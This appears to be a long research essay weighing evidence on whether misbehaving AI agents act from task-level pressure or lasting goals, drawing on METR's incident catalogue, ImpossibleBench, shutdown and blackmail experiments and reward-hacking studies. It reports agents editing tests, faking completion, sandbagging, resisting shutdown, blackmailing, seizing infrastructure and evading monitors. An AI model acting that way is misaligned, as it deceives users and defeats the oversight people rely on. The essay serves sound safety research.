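OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company attributes the models' actions in the incident as a whole to their attempts to solve the evaluations. The outside investigators saw no transcripts of the 19 July intrusion, so they could not check whether that explanation applies to it.

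## What collections of incidents can show

An agent with a goal beyond its task should reveal that goal in unrelated tasks too. A single incident can't show whether it does, so several groups have looked for patterns across collections of incidents.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR compiled the list for its Frontier Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from AI agents working inside the leading AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used those models.

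Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, and included the ones it found most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

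METR rates each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier, rating overreach by how hard the same feat would be for a human and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably.

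These scales measure danger better than intent. An agent that skilfully breaks out of its test environment to finish a calculation would score higher for overreach than a clumsy agent with worse aims. Opus 4.7 is also a slightly awkward choice of grader, since it was the agent in seven of the incidents.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

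The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. Monitors can also fail. METR reports that one of its researchers, playing the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Companies can read a model's chain of thought, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors in the same way.

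The 25 incidents also don't show how often overreach and deception go together in general. Suppose that 20 of 100 cheating solutions involve both. A reviewer looking for interesting cases might pick 12 of those 20 and 6 of the other 80. Both features would then appear in two-thirds of the catalogue, compared with a fifth of all the cheating solutions.

### What "deliberately" means here

METR introduces the catalogue as a set of incidents in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". It presumably means that the agents knew their users would object, because it defines overreach as something an agent does knowingly. The phrase could also describe an agent that acted in order to thwart the user, or one that did something on purpose which turned out to be against the user's wishes, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it kept submitting a form because it expected another confirmation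 page.

The evidence for that knowledge varies. METR has the transcripts of its own 18 cases. It concedes that public material about an incident often contains very little information, which makes grading harder. Outsiders cannot check the two anonymous cases.

Sometimes the act itself is good evidence of intent. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to its task and then widened its confidence interval so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". A wider interval makes an estimate less useful, and the agent's only apparent reason for widening it was to avoid suspicion. Another agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. Both acts would be hard to carry out without some idea of how the reader would react.

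By Ward and colleagues' test, the first agent intended to avoid suspicion, since it would have had no reason to widen the interval if the reader were certain to trust the result. But it sought to avoid suspicion in order to pass, so this is task-level intent. METR similarly concludes from the evidence as a whole that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to complete it. METR knows of no agent outside artificial scenarios that took egregious action to gain long-term power.

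METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That motive need not last. An agent might start unauthorised copies of itself to get help with a hard task, and have no use for them afterwards.

### How often agents cheat

Secure AI Now reports that METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. METR's own summary describes its figure as a minimum covering only runs that appeared to succeed.

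That choice of denominator greatly affects the rate. If 1,000 attempts at a hard task produce 84 honest passes and 16 passes by cheating, cheating accounts for 16% of the passes but only 1.6% of the attempts. If the task were easier and 840 attempts passed honestly, the same 16 cheats would make up about 2% of the passes. A high rate on hard tasks could therefore mean that agents cheat more when they are stuck, or only that honest passes are rare. The figure also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which METR thinks probably happened too.

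### Scheming in public posts

METR's incidents come mostly from the companies and from its own tests. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, instead used posts by ordinary users. They collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded almost 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. After the researchers removed duplicates, 698 incidents had scores of at least 5.

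To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 of the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This shows that the model applies the rubric much as people do, but they all saw the same screenshots, so they could all be wrong about what the agents were doing.

The total of 698 includes "scheming-related" incidents that show only covertness or only misalignment, so it is not a count of scheming. A single action against the user's intentions can count as misalignment. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a volunteer rejected an agent's code for matplotlib, a widely used software library, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent was clearly trying to pressure him, but the post was not covert.

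Under the rubric, a post scores 5 or more only if a mundane explanation is less plausible than scheming, and the scoring model is instructed to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space in a project folder. The agent also deletes a folder of photographs elsewhere on the computer, and the user posts a screenshot. Applying the rubric gives roughly these scores.

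| What the screenshot shows | If the agent made a mistake | If the agent knew what it was doing | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion and the user's complaint | It took the photographs for part of the project | It wanted the space and didn't care whose files they were | 3 |
| Also, a block on its first attempt and a second attempt by another route | It took the block for a technical fault | It recognised that the block was there to stop it | 5 or 6 |
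| Also, a message telling the user that nothing outside the project had changed | It had lost track of what it deleted | It was hiding the deletion | 7 or 8 |

The score depends on how much of the event the user captured. If the screenshot shows only the deletion, the incident scores 3 and is not counted, even if the agent knew what it was doing. Missing such cases is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping out honest mistakes, but it means the total depends partly on how much people's screenshots show.

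Even the last row is weak evidence of a goal beyond the task. The agent might have got around the block to free up the space, then lied so that the user would accept the job as done. The rubric compares scheming with mundane error and has no separate category for an agent that knowingly breaks a rule just to finish its work. METR's scales would treat the two readings differently from the start, because a mistaken deletion isn't overreach.

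Defaulting to mundane error didn't keep every mistake out of the dataset. Among the harms, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that misinterpreted an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. They acknowledge that limited ability may explain the most severe harms they found better than scheming does.

### Growth

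The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month (beginning 12 October 2025) to 319 in the last (ending 12 March 2026). To check whether people were just talking about the subject more, the researchers compared this increase with the growth in two other counts. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and the number that expressed a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that contained a credible incident therefore nearly tripled.

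The increase is far too large to be chance, but this adjustment accounts only for attention, not for how much people used agents, and several popular coding agents came out during those five months. If people used agents three times as much at the end as at the start, that would explain the remaining increase even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

Users may also have become better at documenting incidents. Suppose 1% of incidents reached X with a usable screenshot in the first month and 3% in the last. The true number of incidents would then have risen from 6,500 to about 10,600, a factor of 1.6. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) explains that a reported trend is consistent with a wider range of true trends when a larger share of incidents goes unreported.

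The rule about mundane errors might also add to the growth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect incompetence to become a less plausible excuse as models improve. If the scoring model applied the same assumption, it could have given a newer agent a higher score than an older one for the same deletion.

### Recurrence

Collections of incidents can show that a behaviour recurs. The posts on X describe agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others that got around restrictions or claimed to have done work they hadn't done. This suggests a cause the companies share, such as training agents on scored tasks, rather than one company's mistake.

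One pattern in the posts looks more like a goal beyond the task. Coding agents repeatedly put code into live systems when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that these agents may have acquired an implicit goal of writing code, which they pursue despite restrictions. But a trained habit of finishing coding jobs would also appear across many users and projects. Knowing whether the agents look for new ways to deploy code when the task doesn't call for it would help distinguish the two, but screenshots of finished incidents rarely show this.

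### Which incidents get in

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident reaches a public database only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure and the record reaches someone who will report it. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is likely to meet these conditions, but successful deception is unlikely to, because the user doesn't know there is anything to report. Collections of incidents therefore probably make deceptive agents look clumsier than they are.

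The number of cases per company is especially misleading. In METR's catalogue, 21 of the 24 public incidents come from Anthropic, which may mean only that Anthropic writes more detailed system cards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes another collection of public cases, warns that its counts reflect who publishes and can't be used to estimate how common incidents are or how risky a vendor is. Companies also find more incidents when they look harder, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic reflect how much they invest in detection.

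Many more cases may be unpublished. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* relays a September 2026 Axios report. The reported total includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests that resemble deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, so it isn't comparable with METR's count of 44. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or didn't report.

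Companies also rely on AI to detect many incidents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often act too quickly, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail. If an agent's reasoning persuades the AI monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's did, the incident may never be counted.

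Controlled tests avoid part of this problem because the testers know how many runs there were. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs involved seven models. Only one of the ten runs with unauthorised actions was GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5's. If the runs were divided equally among the models, Mythos 5 would have acted outside its scope in about half of its runs, compared with 8% across all the models.

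Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that measuring propensity, meaning how readily a model schemes, would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not. Nobody outside the companies has that number for ordinary use. Companies could record some of these interactions, along with near misses in which a safeguard stopped the agent.

### Motive

A list of incidents that records only what happened can't establish motive, even if the list is complete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought. *Deviant Machines* (2026) handles this well by giving each incident two ratings, one for confidence that an autonomous agent did it and one for confidence in the explanation. For a case in which OpenAI's agents shared files publicly during training,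 confidence that the agents did it is rated high, and confidence in the explanation is rated low.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter asked for more disclosure about incidents, stressing that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and, for the most serious, to find out what "motives" drove the agent and how training produced them. METR also wants outside experts to be able to examine the training data and run the models themselves, which its own investigators could not do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

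## Experiments that change one condition at a time

An incident happens once, under one set of conditions. In an experiment, researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, change one condition, and count how often its behaviour changes. For example, if an agent cheats only when it has no honest way to pass, it probably isn't cheating for the sake of it. The inference fails if the researchers changed more than they meant to, or if the situation was already pushing the model towards the behaviour.

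### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming often has these faults. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected feats like this without checking how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, one of whose "sentences" was a sixteen-sign request for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it.

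The first of the critique's four objections is that the field relies on anecdotes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test for bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who repeat this story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Studies also often lack control conditions. In one, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might instead have been playing badly.

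Summerfield and colleagues' third complaint is that researchers rarely say what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes pursues the more sinister one. They imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert, but also that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two, although the experiment would have the same structure.

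The last complaint is about words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that a model has beliefs and desires of its own. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being violent offstage.

Researchers who run these tests can fairly reply that some conclusions don't require a control group. If a developer claims that its model never blackmails anyone, a single clear case refutes the claim. One case can also show that a model is able to do something, provided the behavior is too complicated to happen by chance. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. We can't tell from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake.

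Both sides are right, but about different claims. An existence proof shows that a model can do something, but not how readily it does it, because researchers can get almost any behaviour out of a model by asking for it. Claims about intent need controls even more than claims about propensity do, because several motives can produce the same act.

The dispute over language is harder to settle. Defenders of words like "deceive" point out that nobody can define deception without saying what the deceiver believes. They also think the actor comparison supports them, because users have to deal with the character a model usually plays. Summerfield and colleagues accept that some of this language is hard to avoid, but before using it they want researchers to establish that the model had an accurate picture of the facts while it gave a false one. That condition seems reasonable. Experiments can also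 test whether a trait belongs to one role or to the model's usual character, because a trait of the usual character should appear in other scenarios.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat. It takes standard tasks, in which an agent writes code to fit a written description and automatic tests check the result, and alters the tests to contradict the description. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests require different answers to the same question. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so an agent that follows the instructions must fail, and the pass rate shows how often agents cheat.

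On tasks with a single wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those involving large software projects but only 2.9% of those that were short, self-contained problems. Among the eight models in the study, the more capable ones generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents the short problems with contradictory tests and varied the wording of the instructions. Every version prohibited changing the tests. The loosest told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that passed was arguably choosing between two orders. The next version left out the demand to pass, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. They apparently treated passing as the goal even without that instruction. The strictest version told agents to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and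 not to shape their code around it. With that wording, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original tasks, where the tests matched the description.

Unclear instructions explain nearly all of GPT-5's cheating on short problems, but much less of it on large projects. On large projects with strict wording and contradictory tests, GPT-5 still cheated in 54% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. Looser wording raised these rates only to 66% and 55%.

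However, the agents in those runs could not stop early. The software told them about each failed attempt and kept them working for a fixed number of turns, whatever the instructions said about stopping. When Zhong and colleagues added a way to report the fault and quit, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Most of these agents' cheating was therefore a response to being stuck. An agent that valued cheating for its own sake would have had no reason to quit, just as the harm-seeking agent in the workaround example would have had no reason to switch to a better allowed route.

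The exit made much less difference to Opus 4.1. This might be a sign of a stronger drive to pass, but Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, and some may simply have thought they were correcting a mistake. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reversed a faulty test and left a comment in the file explaining why the original couldn't be right. This broke an explicit rule, but the model didn't try to hide it. GPT-5, by contrast, once wrote code that made a value count as equal to any text the tests compared it with, which is difficult to see as fixing a bug.

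Passing the tests therefore shows that the code violates the description, but not always that the agent knew this. Zhong and colleagues describe a case where Opus 4.1 justified a wrong answer by citing compatibility with older software. They can't tell whether the model invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. Some passes may not involve cheating at all. When the researchers hid the tests, almost no agent passed, and most of those that did seem to have written code general enough to handle unexpected cases.

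Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. This counts against the simple idea that difficulty drives agents to cheat, although Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to understand a large project fairly well before it can find a shortcut. It also means that the high rate of cheating METR found among successes on hard tasks may be largely because honest successes were rare.

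### Why models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran an experiment that many people took as evidence of a will to survive. Thorstad (2026) describes the fullest version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

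The models had a task to finish and no instruction to let the shutdown happen, so their resistance isn't very surprising. Palisade then told them to comply with any shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade added that complying took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it triggered the shutdown immediately, without looking around first. They ran each version 1,000 times.

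| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, which did not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message might appear, and an order to comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with the shutdown after the task was finished | 100% |

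Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the model was trying to finish its task and didn't know which instruction took priority. The model's reasoning supports this. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance notice, it mentioned finishing its task or saving its progress. It also often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the model to someone in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game and wonders whether the real challenge is to get around the announcement.

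The third row changes two things at once. Its prompt stated which instruction took priority, and it also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clarifying how to comply.

The experiment in the last row is better evidence about motive because it keeps the original wording and removes only the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down. It is close to Ward and colleagues' test, with the finished task as the guaranteed outcome. Once the task was finished, Gemini no longer needed to stay on, and it never resisted. The o3 and o4-mini models also complied in all 500 of their runs. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted at least as much when the shutdown came after the last problem.

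The fourth row shows that the threat of replacement couldn't override a very clear order. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, since a model might have one and still obey, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda note. No failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Palisade's researchers mostly agree with this account. They had not attributed the resistance to a wish to survive, and they also think a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. But they disagree about how much the clarified instructions prove. Palisade's own clarifications did not end resistance in every model, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who tried those clarifications in their environment, also found them less effective than their own prompts. There are also so many possible prompts that somebody can nearly always find one that removes a given behaviour, and finding it doesn't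 show what the model would do under prompts nobody tried.

In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, critics argued that "finish the task, so avoid being switched off" is the reasoning that has worried safety researchers for years. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so an agent could arrive at it afresh in every session without having a lasting goal. A defender of the post replied that a model that adopts a goal from its prompt differs importantly from one with its own goal that carries over between contexts. The operator can restrain the first with limits in the prompt, but this may not work on the second.

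The critics are right that an agent can be dangerous without any goal beyond its task. Task-level intent was enough for the attack on Hugging Face. But the defender's distinction between task-level intent and a further goal still matters for predicting what an agent will do next and for choosing a remedy. The shutdown experiments suggest task-level intent, but they used a trivial task that could harm nobody, as Thorstad points out, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model.

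### When clearer instructions hide the incentive

Confusion about what the user wants also seems to explain some cases of models deliberately doing badly on tests. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) re-examines one such case, in which a model takes an arithmetic test and reads in a file that scoring above 50% will prevent its deployment and lead to training that removes some of its knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 could score nearly 100% but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, so it looked as though it was protecting itself.

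R1's reasoning suggested a different reason for its low scores. It often interpreted the prompt's statement "We want to determine whether you can be deployed" to mean that the user wanted it to be deployable, and so to score badly. When Gerson and Aditya removed that statement and rewrote the file in two ways, R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% with one version and 4.2% with the other, close to its ordinary error rate. The same approach reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero.

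This is good evidence that R1 was confused, but Gerson and Aditya changed more than the ambiguous statement. They also made the file longer. In one version, they marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers, and in the other they moved it to a list of changes at the bottom. A model that did care about deployment might have missed the passage or given it less weight. Removing only the ambiguous statement would separate the two explanations better.

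A companion article, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, reports that changing the prompt or environment was by far its team's most effective way to check a hypothesis about motive, but acknowledges that it is hard to know what a change has altered. The team recommends combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. In another case, they found that R1 had deceived to stay consistent with earlier behaviour the researchers had written for it.

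Gerson and Aditya warn against nudges for a similar reason. In one of their environments, a model has to describe every file in a folder. One file is a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, advising the model to leave the note out of its report to avoid being retrained. A model that omits the note may be protecting itself or just following advice. Because the note supplies both the bad action and a reason for it, the experiment can't show whether the model would have come up with either on its own.

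### Blackmail with and without a conflict

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment of this kind and the one Summerfield and colleagues criticise most. A model working as a company's email assistant learned from fictional messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

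Summerfield and colleagues point out that the story put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Anthropic presented the experiment as a stress test, so this doesn't undermine the claim that models can do such things, but the 96% doesn't measure how likely the model is to blackmail someone in ordinary use. As in the workaround example, it would be more informative to give the model an honest option that might succeed, such as appealing to another manager, and then raise its chance of success until the blackmail stopped.

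Anthropic varied both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement. When the model's goal matched the company's and nobody planned to replace it, almost no model misbehaved, so merely coming across a secret does not explain the blackmail. When Anthropic kept the threat of replacement but assured the models that their successors would share their goals, many still tried blackmail.

That last result is the strongest hint of a goal beyond the task in any of these experiments. If the model wanted only to see its assigned goal achieved, a successor with the same goal should have been good enough. But the model might not have believed the assurance that its successor shared its goal. It might also have been continuing a stock plot in which a machine discovers a plan to switch it off and finds compromising information. Anthropic could test the second explanation by changing the story while keeping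 the incentives the same, as Summerfield and colleagues suggest in their dessert example.

Opus 4 sometimes said in its reasoning whether it thought the scenario was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the excuse that the model was playing along with what it took to be a game, because it should then have chosen blackmail more often when it thought it was being tested.

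Comparing runs by whether the model said it believed the scenario was real isn't really an experiment, because Anthropic didn't decide which runs ended up in which group. A model already leaning towards a refusal might be more likely to remark that the setup looks artificial, and then the remark wouldn't be the cause of its restraint. A model's stated beliefs also may not be its real ones. Inserting the belief into otherwise identical transcripts, as Anthropic later did with its internal research model, is a better design because the researchers control which runs get it.

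In the later cybersecurity incidents, by contrast, believing that nothing was real made models more willing to attack. Hsu and Arnesen's finding about a test's purpose could explain why the two results differ, since a model that suspects its ethics are being tested has a reason to behave well. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that models in a fully simulated environment sometimes carried out attacks nobody had requested.

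Researchers at the University of California have since studied whether models protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports that they did so more when they knew of other models in the scenario, a behaviour the researchers call peer preservation. The researchers suggest that models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either tendency would extend beyond a single task, and might help explain why some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own chances to help their peers. But a model trained on human writing would also protect a colleague in danger if it were only continuing the story. To rule this out, researchers would need to test a scenario in which protecting the other model disadvantages the model being tested and no part of the text invites sympathy.

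### Whether cheating spreads

So far, most of the evidence points to agents that cheat to pass. That is less reassuring if learning to cheat can give a model worse aims in general, as Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reports. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing those tasks. For example, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

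The researchers then changed what the model read about cheating during training. When its instructions described cheating as acceptable, a method Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, the model cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same acts earned the same rewards in both versions, so the rewarded acts can't be the whole cause of the wider misbehaviour. It seems to depend on the model learning that it is the sort of agent that breaks rules. Similarly, learning to bluff at cards doesn't usually make someone a liar elsewhere, because bluffing is part of the game, but getting used to marking the cards might.

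So the agents in two incidents might cheat in the same way and at the same rate, but only one would carry bad aims into its other work. The difference would come from how each was trained to regard cheating, and an investigator couldn't detect it by watching them cheat.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. As a control, they also trained copies in the same way but with the cheats disabled, so any change in those copies must come from something other than learning to cheat.

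When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most training runs. The effects on other behaviour were much less consistent. Most of the cheating models did worse than the controls on tests of whether they would disrupt a monitoring system and whether they would frame a colleague, but the largest model barely changed. The four worst runs in this setting scored only about 4% to 6% on an overall measure of misbehaviour.

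Results were more mixed for the models that learned about the cheats from training documents. One run of the smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of tests, but the control for that model had also drifted towards misbehaviour, so it isn't clear how much of the framing came from cheating. In two of the four models, the documents raised the misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its model. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour score fell.

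The replication shows that a model can learn to cheat without acquiring worse aims. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, since the models and training methods differ, and some open models did get worse. The control matters because without it, the 65% would look like a dramatic confirmation.

Even a clear spread of bad behaviour wouldn't establish that a model had acquired a single lasting goal. Framing a colleague, disrupting a monitor and giving hostile answers to questions don't obviously serve one aim. A general readiness to break rules would produce all of them, and Carlsmith's messy kind of system might have such a readiness. That would be dangerous, but it wouldn't be scheming, which requires the behaviours to work together as means to an end.

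### Consistent aims or a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something related to this, which is how consistently models fail. They ran each question or task at least 30 times in most experiments and split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model errs in the same way every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and near 1 when its errors are almost all inconsistent.

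Suppose two models answer a question with four options, and each is right in 40% of runs. Model A always picks the same wrong option in the other 60%, while model B spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. Using squared errors, one of the versions tried, both models have an error of 1.2. For A, 0.72 of this is bias and 0.48 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 40%. For B, 0.48 is bias and 0.72 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%.

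Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among runs of the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally coherent or less so, though that trend was noisy.

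"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a bad goal. If so, looking for a plan behind every incident is a mistake. Some agents that work for hours and end up doing something strange may have no consistent reason for it, and may act differently if run again. The internal research model in Anthropic's report may be an example, since it stopped when it recognised a real company but rarely did so in reruns.

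One problem with applying this to reward hacking, which Hägele and colleagues raise themselves, is that they chose tasks whose scores matched what people wanted. Incidents involving a narrow objective are cases where the training objective is wrong. In such cases, they expect that bias from that objective could come to dominate as models improve, and they therefore recommend more research on reward hacking.

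The other problem is that the measure depends on how the researchers describe the outcome. In a test with only two outcomes, an agent either behaves or misbehaves. If it misbehaves in a share q of runs, its error is q, its bias squared is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. Rare misbehaviour therefore always counts as inconsistent on this measure. An agent that acts outside its scope in 8% of runs would be 92% incoherent, even if it were scheming carefully.

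An agent can also be inconsistent in its methods but quite consistent in its aim. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 used four different kinds of cheating on the contradictory software tasks, each in more than 14% of cases. A measure of which method it chose would show much more variance than a measure of whether it ended up with a pass. Bratman expects an agent with an intention to look for different routes to the same result, so variety of method can even be evidence of intention.

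### Separating the task from a goal beyond it

The most useful manipulations are those for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

| What the researchers change | Agent that wants only to pass | Agent that also has a goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Make the rules clearer | Often complies | Often complies, at least when watched |
| Offer an honest way to pass or quit | Takes it | Takes it unless the forbidden route also serves the other goal |
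| Let it finish the task before the threat arrives | Has no reason to resist | Still resists |
| Threaten the suspected goal while the task is safe | Has no reason to react | Acts to protect the goal |
| Give it an unrelated task with a new route to the suspected goal | Ignores the route | Takes the route |

Clearer rules help separate a misunderstanding from overreach, which is how Rajamanoharan and Nanda mainly used them. Such rules are a poor way to separate the two kinds of agent in the table, because an agent with a lasting goal may obey a clear order when disobedience would expose it. Giving the agent the option to quit is more informative, but only if the forbidden route offers something that quitting doesn't. GPT-5's willingness to quit impossible coding tasks shows that it didn't value the cheating itself, but provides little evidence about goals that cheating on a coding test couldn't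 have advanced.

The next two rows remove the task as a motive. Shutting the model down after the last maths problem is a useful control because its pass should already be safe. Blackmail despite a like-minded successor is worth following up because the assigned goal should be safe with that successor. Any remaining resistance in either case needs another explanation, but the researchers also have to check that the model believed its pass or goal was safe.

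An unrelated task can help distinguish a goal from a habit only if it offers a new route to the suspected goal, because habits also transfer between tasks. An agent trained to search for credentials when it gets stuck may do so in a spreadsheet task as readily as in a hacking exercise. A better test would be an easy spreadsheet task in which the agent could gain lasting access to a server only by a method it never used in training. Habit would give the agent little reason to look for that method, but a goal of gaining access would.

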